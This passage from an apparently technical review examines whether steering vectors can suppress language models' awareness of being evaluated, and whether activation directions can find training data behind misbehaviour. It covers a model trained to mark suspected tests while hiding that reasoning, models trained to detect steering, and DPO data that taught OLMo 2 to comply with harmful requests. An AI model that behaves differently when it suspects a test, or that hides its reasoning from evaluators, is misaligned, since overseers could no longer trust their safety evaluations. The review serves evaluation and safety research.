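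At its best layer, this direction separated real user conversations from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at several other layers the AUROC was below 0.5. Benchmark questions also differ from user conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because the 16 pairs have matched wording, but they also cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can confound such probes.

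Another language model then rated how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts strategically). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The ratings were almost unrelated to the probe's scores for the same prompts. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was no higher than that of random directions.

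Even so, steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by about 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3 32B responded irregularly and returned empty text at many settings. Heidari and colleagues left those cases out of the averages.

Their strongest additions were about as long as a typical activation, because they scaled the direction to that length and varied its strength between −1 and 1. If the direction is at right angles to the original activation, adding it at either extreme turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, while adding it at a strength of 0.2 turns the activation by 11 degrees and makes it 2% longer.

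The results show that steering along the direction can make a model write about being tested. A stress test needs the opposite effect. Steering towards deployment didn't reliably lower the ratings, but they were already so close to zero that the experiment could hardly have detected a fall. The vector was made by subtracting prompts about users from prompts about evaluators, so the rise in ratings may only show that it makes the model write about evaluators, as a vector for Paris produces text about Paris. The model could do this without believing that an evaluator is present.

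Heidari and colleagues also compared successive training stages of the Olmo models. The direction barely changed after the first round of fine-tuning (the cosine between later versions was at least 0.998), so a researcher might be able to reuse it within one training run. It was less similar to the direction in the base models, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83. They write in the abstract that steering became more effective at every stage, but this is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, steering had the largest effect on the base model.

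### A model that marks suspected tests

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that signals when it has recognised an evaluation. They trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on about 164,000 synthetic documents. These describe a fictional family of models, the X100 series, which put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. A system prompt that identifies the model as an X100 makes the behaviour more reliable.

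They compared two ways of changing the model's view of its situation. The first adds a sentence to the system prompt saying that the interaction is an evaluation, that it is deployment, or that it is not an evaluation. The second adds a direction from Hua and colleagues to the model's activations at six layers. Each addition is 10% of the activation's length when steering towards evaluation and 12% towards deployment. They picked the settings that had the greatest effect without harming performance. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain the symbol.

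| Prompts | No steering | Prompt: evaluation | Vector: evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Prompt: not an evaluation | Vector: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6 | 93.9 | 37.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
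| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors don't work as well as prompts. That is clearly true for steering towards evaluation, but for suppression, which a stress test needs, it depends on the prompt. The vector lowered the rate further than telling the model it was deployed on all 14 datasets they compared. They suggest that this prompt is weak because a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time. But on exam questions, where the model was most certain, the vector left the rate at 90.6%, while one sentence saying that this was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%.

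The prompt may have worked partly because the model had learned a rule about when to print the symbol, and the prompt indicated how the rule applied. The model could follow the rule without changing its assessment of the situation. A model that hides its behaviour from evaluators has no reason to rely on such a prompt, and might even treat it as a sign of a test. The main advantage of steering is that it doesn't depend on the model accepting what the prompt says.

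The model also responds to only some of the relevant cues. It prints the symbol more often on prompts that look like test questions to the original Qwen model (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly less often on prompts where the original model comments on the intent behind the request (−0.09). Most safety evaluations rely on requests of the second kind. On HarmBench, the model printed the symbol only 5.0% of the time before steering, so steering had little awareness to suppress.

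Donnelly and colleagues also used the same direction as a probe, to predict which prompts would lead to the symbol. Just before the model started reasoning, the probe's median AUROC across four datasets was 0.485, no better than guessing. It reached 0.931 on BBH, but those prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. So a direction can strongly affect whether the model prints the symbol without predicting when the model would print it on its own. A low projection after steering is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer recognises the test.

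### Directions between success and failure

The other kind of stress test is older and comes from image classification. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, wanted to find groups of inputs on which a classifier fails consistently, without asking people to label the groups in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out images with known labels.
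2. Convert each image into a vector with CLIP, a separate model that places images and captions in a shared space.
3. For each class, fit a linear classifier that separates the images the original classifier got right from those it got wrong.
4. Sort images or captions along that linear classifier's direction.

One test of the method used a classifier that labels faces as young or old. Its training data was chosen so that most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely failures. Ranking images by the classifier's own confidence picked out these groups less consistently.

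To name a failure, they compare specific captions with a general one. If r is the vector for "a photo of a person" and c is the vector for "a photo of a person with a moustache", they calculate

ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and measure how well ĉ lines up with the failure direction. Subtracting r removes what the two captions share, so the score depends on the moustache. The method can choose only from the captions that someone has supplied. In a test with 20 broad categories, such as aquatic mammals, Jain and colleagues removed most examples of one animal or object from each category's training data. The top-ranked caption named the missing type in 80% of the categories.

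They also applied the method to data without a planted flaw. For a classifier trained on a fifth of a standard image dataset, the direction for cats marked white cats on grass as difficult and brown cats as easy. The classifier was less accurate on real images close to the "difficult" captions. They also mixed the direction into a caption's vector and had an image generator draw the result. The classifier did worse on these generated "difficult" images than on neutral ones.

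The generated images are the closest thing here to steering. But the researchers add the direction in CLIP's space and then give the tested model an ordinary image, so an unnatural internal state can't have caused the mistake. A person can also check whether the image really shows a cat.

In a test on chest X-rays from patients without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the classifier was wrong on 12.6% of the images, and the method flagged 28.1% of them. Even if it caught every error, at most 45% of the flagged images would be real mistakes. But the method did lead the researchers to a pattern in the errors. X-rays taken from the front, which hospitals use when a patient can't stand, made up 38.2% of the images and 55.4% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 18% for those X-rays and 9% for the rest. The classifier may have been using the patient's position as a clue to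 illness.

Jain and colleagues found that the method worked less well on the classifier's own activations. They think a classifier may memorise the few older women in its training data, so that new images of older women end up elsewhere in its activation space. A failure direction in CLIP's space therefore describes the inputs on which the classifier fails, but doesn't show that the classifier represents those failures along any direction. It also captures only the most prominent failure of each class. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) say in *PRIME* that methods of this type often produce poor descriptions and groups of images with little in common.

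### Uneven effects across inputs

When researchers steer the tested model itself, an average effect can hide large differences between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 towards 36 behaviours and personality traits. Each test question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and Braun measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between them. The preference moved away from the behaviour on roughly a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

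Suppose steering raises the preference by 1.5 units on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 unit on the rest. The average rises by 0.67 units, which looks like success even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions. If the aim was to suppress evaluation awareness, steering would have increased it on those questions.

Uneven steering also makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose a model would misbehave on 2% of prompts if it didn't suspect a test, and an evaluation has 200 prompts. If steering removes the suspicion every time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If steering works on only 40% of the prompts and the model behaves well on the others, that chance is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%.

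Braun found two measurements that predict how reliably a vector will steer, and a researcher can calculate both before steering. The first is how well the differences within training pairs agree with their mean. When every difference has length 1, the average cosine between the differences and their mean equals the length of the mean. For example, the differences (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have mean (0.5, 0), which has length 0.5, and their cosines with it are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. The second is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the direction, relative to their spread.

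Changing the training prompts helped very little. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and got vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of these vectors. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. The experiments used only one older model and questions with two possible answers, so the exact shares may not apply to current models.

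For most of the 36 behaviours, Braun's vectors also needed about 150 pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the vectors from 500 pairs. The evaluation-awareness directions come from only 16 pairs. Those pairs have nearly identical wording, so the directions from individual pairs may be much more similar to each other than Braun's are. This would be easy to check.

### One strength for all conditions

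Researchers often choose a steering vector's strength using simple prompts, then apply the vector to longer or more unusual ones. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by keeping one strength for each combination of method and model while adding role-play instructions, changing the prompt template or encoding the question in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

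Ding and colleagues required a steering method to pass three tests. It had to control the behaviour reliably on ordinary prompts, leave general abilities intact, and keep most of its effect in the worst of the altered conditions. For refusal, they report results for two methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. None of the eight combinations passed the control test. Four preserved general abilities, and one of those also passed the robustness test.

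The Base64 results are difficult to interpret. On hallucination questions, steering with a difference in means raised the average probability that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the right answer from 0.59 to 0.78. When the questions were encoded in Base64, the steered average was only 0.49. All 16 steered results that Ding and colleagues give for Base64, across both behaviours, lie between 0.46 and 0.51. We'd expect this if models this small couldn't read the encoded questions and chose between two answers at random. We would need the unsteered scores on the same encoded questions to attribute the low results to steering.

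Their robustness measure has a related weakness. It divides the steered score in the altered condition by the steered score on ordinary prompts, so a vector that does nothing would get a perfect ratio of 1 as long as the model's unsteered behaviour was the same in both. A combination can therefore pass the robustness test after failing the control test.

The changes to roles and templates are more informative, because the models could still read the questions. These changes moved the scores by between −0.15 and +0.13, sometimes in the direction of the steering and sometimes against it. Researchers running a stress test can recalibrate the steering strength for each scenario, unlike a company that has to fix it before release. But they can't assume that the same vector does the same thing in role-plays, coding tasks and long conversations.

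### Models that notice the vector

Steering a model to forget that it is in a test would be self-defeating if the model could detect the steering and infer that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model reported 95.5% of the additions and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported a vector when there was none. Without the fine-tuning, the same models reported at most 8.1% of the additions.

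The paper derives how easy a vector is to detect in principle. If activations vary normally around their expected value with covariance Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio for a known vector v at strength α is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

In the earlier example with cats and happiness, activations have a variance of 1.01 along the happy direction, (0.6, 0.8), and 0.01 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). A steering vector of length 1 therefore has a ratio of length to standard deviation of about 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Steering is harder to detect along directions in which activations already vary a lot. The ratio also roughly measures how unnatural the steered activation is, which matters even if the model never detects the steering.

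The trained detectors mainly recognised vectors similar to those used in training. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, detection ranged from 64% to 96% for vectors whose cosine with the training type was about 0.7 or more. It was at most 9% for vectors with a cosine below 0.3, such as principal components. The model also correctly ignored random noise of the same length 94% of the time. A researcher might therefore avoid detection by finding the steering vector another way.

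Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because the originals often produced garbled text under strong steering, while the trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also reduced Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

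For now, this objection is mostly about future models. Fonseca Rivera and Africa mention earlier tests by Lindsey, in which production Claude models did not detect steering reliably. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces reliable detection. But the assumption that a model can't notice steering needs to be checked for each model, and a simple way to do this is to ask the steered model whether anything seems unusual.

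### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which auditors used on Claude Opus 4.6, offer another way to look for hidden awareness by turning activations into written descriptions. Unlike steering, they don't change the model or require someone to choose a concept in advance, so a description can mention something nobody thought to look for. But a fluent description may still be wrong about the activation, whereas steering produces behaviour that researchers can observe.

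Donnelly and colleagues tested a related tool, an activation oracle, and their results show why such claims need checking. The oracle is a copy of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. They asked it whether the model that marks suspected tests believed it was in evaluation or deployment, then measured how well the oracle's preference between the two answers predicted whether the model used its symbol. The best version had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four datasets. The same model without the oracle fine-tuning reached 0.580 when they chose the best of its 18 readings, so much of the oracle's modest score may not come from its training. Another method, which translates activations into the words they make more likely later on, did somewhat better at 0.717, but it was close to chance on one dataset.

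These figures aren't direct evidence about natural language autoencoders, which are a different method. Steering could also complement them. If an autoencoder's description shows that the model suspects a test, a researcher can build a direction for that suspicion, steer against it and see whether the behaviour changes.

### When a steered failure counts as evidence

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in an ordinary evaluation but complies when researchers steer it along a direction meant to represent deployment. Before concluding that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, they need to rule out several other explanations.

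Steering along a direction is a valid stress test only if it changes the property the direction is named for. A vector for "talking to a real user" might also make the model more eager to help, and that alone could weaken its refusals. One check is to apply the vector to a model that doesn't recognise the evaluation, or to prompts where it makes no difference whether the user is real. If compliance rises just as much, evaluation awareness isn't the explanation. Models with a known hidden behaviour, such as those of Hua and colleagues and of Donnelly and colleagues, allow a more direct check, provided their behaviour depends on cues similar to those in the real evaluation.

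The output also has to stay coherent, and researchers should count the incoherent responses. If 400 of 1,000 steered responses are empty and 60 of the others are harmful, the failure rate is 6% of all responses or 10% of the non-empty ones. The model should also still be able to do unrelated tasks at the same steering strength. Fluent output isn't enough to show this, because the models trained to detect steering wrote fluently even when their answers were wrong.

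Random directions of the same length, added at the same layers and positions, should not produce the same failure. Some safety behaviour may be so fragile that almost any disturbance breaks it, which would be worth knowing but would have nothing to do with evaluation awareness. If the chosen direction were no different from a random one, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions would be 1 in 20. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's readings with random directions, but their main steering results have no such comparison.

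Steering along a random direction is a rather weak control. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any given concept, so steering along it hardly changes anything the model represents. Directions for real but unrelated concepts, such as formality or the language of the text, make a stricter control.

Finally, natural inputs should be able to produce the same behaviour. Steering can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and a failure in that state may never occur in use. The best evidence is an ordinary prompt that causes the same failure without steering. For evaluation awareness, this could be a more realistic version of the scenario, with the obvious signs of a test removed. Failure directions have an advantage here because researchers can use them to find real images or texts, then test those on the unmodified model.

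If researchers find a prompt that produces the same failure without steering, they no longer need the steered result as evidence, and steering has served as a way to search for failures. If they can't find one after a serious search, the steered failure still shows that the model is capable of the behaviour and that something in its activations prevents it. It doesn't show that the model would ever behave that way without steering.

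## Whether directions can find and select training data

Filtering data with a direction doesn't change the model's activations, so it avoids the main problem with steering. The decisive test is to retrain the model without the selected examples, because examples can look suspicious and still have no effect on the model. Selecting examples with the direction also has to work better than having a language model read them.

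### Persona vectors and the projection difference

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. To find one, they have a model answer questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under others that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of answers.

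They used these vectors to predict how a dataset would change a model before fine-tuning it. Their score, the projection difference, compares each response in the dataset with the one the model would have given anyway. For a prompt x, a dataset response y and the model's own response y′, it is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector and a is the average activation over the response.

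Suppose the persona vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8), and a dataset contains three examples. In the first, the response calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece. In the second, the response is a warm birthday message the user asked for. In the third, the response briefly agrees with a wrong sum.

| Example | Dataset response | Its projection | Model's own response | Its projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
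| Poem | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Birthday message | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (3, 3.5) | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Wrong sum | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The birthday message scores well above the wrong sum on the projection of the dataset response alone. But the model already writes warm birthday messages, so training on this example would change it little. The wrong sum ranks second on projection difference, and the birthday message ranks last. The difference averages about 1.73 over the dataset, which suggests that fine-tuning would make the model more sycophantic.

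*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the correlation between such projections and later changes in behaviour as strong. But a score that predicts which of several datasets will make a model sycophantic doesn't necessarily identify which examples in that dataset are responsible.

### Projections as a shortcut for influence

The usual way to find responsible examples is with influence functions. These estimate how much some measured quantity φ would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

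influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the training loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of L's second derivatives. φ is often the loss on one test answer, but this choice tends to favour training examples that share words with that answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead set φ to the projection of a test activation onto a concept's direction v.

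They then simplify the formula until it becomes the projection difference:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores how the weights interact.
2. Replace the matrix that links the test prompt's gradients to the training example's gradients with the identity too. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which measures how far one training step would push the activation along v.
3. Replace that push with the difference between the activation for the dataset response and the activation for the model's own response.

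Dropping the term for the model's own response as well leaves v · a(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with the full method. The full method's time excludes preparing H⁻¹, which takes a lot of computation.

The third step is more a plausible guess than a derivation, because two responses can differ in ways unrelated to the training gradient. Kowal and colleagues found that scores from the fast methods correlated only weakly with those from ordinary influence functions, which suggests that a lot gets lost. They concluded that the two families of methods measure fundamentally different kinds of influence.

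### Removing misaligned examples

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues used this effect to test their methods on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They built four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flaws were misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed some, retrained each model and had a language model rate its answers for evil or sycophancy.

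Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the trait substantially, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture had an evil score near 1%, and the model trained on the selected part scored about ten times higher.

The full method did best throughout. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble the behaviour the persona vector represents. Maths mistakes don't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them produces it. On these, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable.

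The ranking of methods changed on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2 base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a good result for the method that needs the least compute, but the evil score was tiny even without filtering. The main comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to have a language model read the conversations and drop the toxic ones.

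Like other supervised directions, persona vectors cover only traits chosen in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight of them to two versions of training data for each of seven false facts. It reports that all eight directions had perfect AUROCs on held-out examples, but only the sycophancy direction separated the two versions on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Sycophancy was also the hardest of the eight traits to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

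### An unexpected behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri start from a change in the model's behaviour, so they don't need a list of traits. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one.

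For a test prompt p, let r₀ be the model's response before this stage and r₁ its response afterwards. The behaviour-change vector is

ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀),

where ā is the average activation over the response tokens. A training pair with prompt q, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻ has the datapoint vector

ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻).

All four activations come from the model before DPO. A training pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the behaviour changed along (3, 4) and the pair's vector is (4, 3), the score is 24/25 = 0.96. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses would make it −0.96. The cosine ignores length, so a pair with the vector (0.4, 0.3) also scores 0.96, even though its two responses are much more alike.

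To look for unknown changes, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 350 real user prompts and 350 training pairs, calculated the score for every combination, and clustered prompts and pairs with similar scores. One cluster showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another that it had learned to give longer replies to short greetings. They confirmed both changes on new responses, where the average reply to a greeting grew from about 20 to 34 tokens and bold markers became roughly six times as common.

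A third group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. Some of these showed that the model refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Standard safety tests would probably miss this pattern. On 120 prompts of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, compared with almost never before DPO. The 32-billion-parameter version complied 25% of the time.

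The training pairs in the same group suggested a cause, because for some harmful requests the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user asks for a medieval British insult and the accepted response supplies it. The developers had collected responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-scoring response as the accepted one.

A person had to look through the clusters to notice this behaviour. Using a language model to compare the two checkpoints' answers might also have revealed it, but Xiao and Aranguri don't report testing this.

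### Removing pairs and swapping labels

To find the responsible pairs, they generated 150 more prompts that triggered the behaviour and averaged the behaviour-change vectors at layer 20. Adding this average to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one. They then ranked all 378,341 training pairs, removed or swapped the top-ranked ones, and repeated the whole DPO stage.

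They compared this ranking with a gradient method related to influence functions, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. The original percentage was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
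| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

The direction has the best result for both removal and swapping, and removing the pairs it ranked highest clearly works better than removing random ones. But it needs 30,000 pairs to outperform the other two methods. At 3,000 removals, both of them did better, and the judge had already achieved most of the possible reduction. A second judge, which also rated how well each response followed instructions, reached 3.17% at that size. Having a judge read the text therefore worked better when the goal was to discard as little data as possible.

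The swapping results are harder to explain. If each pair shifted the model by an amount proportional to its score, removing a pair would eliminate that shift and swapping the pair would reverse it, so swapping should have about twice the effect. With 3,000 pairs, swapping had less effect than removal for all three rankings. With 12,000, swapping the pairs selected using the direction left the rate at 6.33%, which is worse than swapping random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of corrected pairs may be necessary, but training noise could also contribute. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18%, and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%. The reported error bars come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

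Swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered accuracy on school maths problems, from 72.5% to 68.2% when the direction selected the pairs and to 68.5% when they were selected at random. The loss therefore comes from reversing so many preferences, however the pairs are selected. Removing pairs didn't noticeably harm maths scores.

For each method, Xiao and Aranguri also identified the four source models that contributed disproportionately to the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair containing a response from any of them. The harmful rate fell to 2.33% when they removed the four models identified using the direction. Removing the four identified using the judge gave 3.03%, and a variant that takes the highest score over the 150 separate vectors reached 1.17%, the lowest rate in the study. However, the removals differed greatly in size, because the direction's four models had supplied about 99,000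 accepted responses, or 26% of the dataset, and the judge's four only about 32,000.

### What the ranking costs

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include making the direction, which was expensive. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts, ran each 100 times both with and without a formatting instruction on each of two checkpoints, and had a language model rate the 3.2 million responses. The judge rated about 757,000 responses to rank the training data, so if each rating costs the same, the ratings alone for making the direction cost around $2,100.

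One could probably make a good direction with far fewer prompts, and the same direction can score further datasets cheaply. But for a single dataset, the direction doesn't seem to have saved money. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for such comparisons. A method that traces behaviour to data should beat cheap classifiers on new data at equal total cost, including the cost of discovering what to look for.

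The evidence from retraining also covers only one behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri ran the clustering on OLMo 3 as well, and found that DPO had raised the rate at which it went along with harmful role-play from 39.3% to 70.0% on the prompts in that group. They didn't retrain OLMo 3 to check which data was responsible.

### A judge that reads the data

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee compared the same kinds of method in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, starting with a case where they knew which examples caused the unwanted behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment. The probe was a logistic regression fitted to synthetic responses with and without the behaviour. The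 activation method compared the shift in each document's activations during fine-tuning with the shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
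| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge clearly performed best here, though the task suits a judge because bad financial advice is easy to recognise among ordinary conversations. The probe also did well, considering that it left 1,417 of the harmful examples in the data. Influence functions removed more of the harmful examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so counting correctly identified examples is a poor substitute for retraining the model and measuring its misalignment.

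Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that a small version of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning, with about 25,000 documents, had produced or strengthened. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and compared them with models trained after random removal.

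Targeted removal reliably reduced only one behaviour, refusal. Probes and judges worked best there, and probes cost much less to run. For the other behaviours, no method consistently beat random removal. Removing 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings any less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid". Stripping the bold markers from the training documents also didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

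Most of these behaviours also appeared after training only on coding problems, which suggests why filtering failed. Earlier training may already have taught the model an assistant persona that formats text, balances opinions and comforts people, and almost any assistant-like data may then bring it out. Alternatively, every document may teach a little of each behaviour. In either case, no small group of documents is responsible, so there would be nothing useful to select even with a perfect direction for the behaviour.

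The judge in these tests was prompted to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging. A more direct prompt might have worked better for feelings. But the judge's prompt can't explain why removing the bold markers had no effect, and the probes failed too. Rosser and Lee used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1% of the original dataset, so full-scale training might also give different results.

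### Changing what the examples teach

How training examples are used may matter more than which ones are selected. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with abstentions made the models abstain more often, while replacing the responses with confident answers made the models abstain less often. Both changes had larger effects when applied to the selected examples than to random ones.

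Luo and colleagues also tried selecting the examples whose activations projected furthest onto a direction for unanswerable questions. This worked about as well as influence functions when the responses were rewritten to discourage abstention, but much worse when they were rewritten to encourage it. They think many of the selected examples already contained abstentions, so rewriting them changed little. A direction finds examples that resemble the concept, and the model may have the least left to learn from those. The projection difference would help because it subtracts what the model already does.

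In a test on refusal, replacing responses in random training examples had about half the effect of replacing selected ones. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a safety score of 0.841 on the harmful requests in HarmBench. Replacing the responses that best supported refusal with unsafe ones lowered the score to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. Deleting selected examples lowered the score slightly less than deleting random ones (0.825 versus 0.806). Encouraging refusal by rewriting the examples that already supported it lowered the score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 0.516 to 0.252.

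### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens instead of documents, because a harmful passage may occupy only two sentences of a long and otherwise useful document. As a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge, they tried to reduce models' medical knowledge while preserving their performance in biology and other subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and either ignored the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

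Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while doing less damage to biology, and the effect grew with model size. A model trained without filtering matched the largest token-filtered model on medical text using less than 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

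Directions play a smaller part in this method than in the others, because they only help to train the classifier that filters the corpus. Rathi and Radford use a sparse autoencoder to label example tokens as medical or not, then use those labels to train a classifier that needs little compute to filter the whole corpus. They report that the autoencoder's labels are better than those from supervised methods. Medical text is much easier to recognise than a trait like deception, and a filter can remove most of it without identifying which texts were most influential.

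Matlin and colleagues describe similar evidence from Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to study toxicity in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-ranked 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Penalising about 2% of tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

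### Autoencoder features as a catalogue

Sparse autoencoders can also describe a whole dataset. One can run every example through the autoencoder, count how often each latent is active, and compare the counts with those from another dataset. If a latent for apologies is active in 6% of accepted responses and 2% of rejected ones, training on those pairs may teach the model to apologise more. The counts could also help to diversify a dataset, by favouring new examples whose latents are rare in the existing data.

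Such comparisons produce many false positives. With 16,000 latents and a significance threshold of 1%, about 160 would differ significantly between two random halves of the same dataset. The labels can also be wrong, as with the "living room" latent that hardly responded to French. A difference in counts is therefore a reason to read the examples, but retraining is needed to show whether the difference affects the model.

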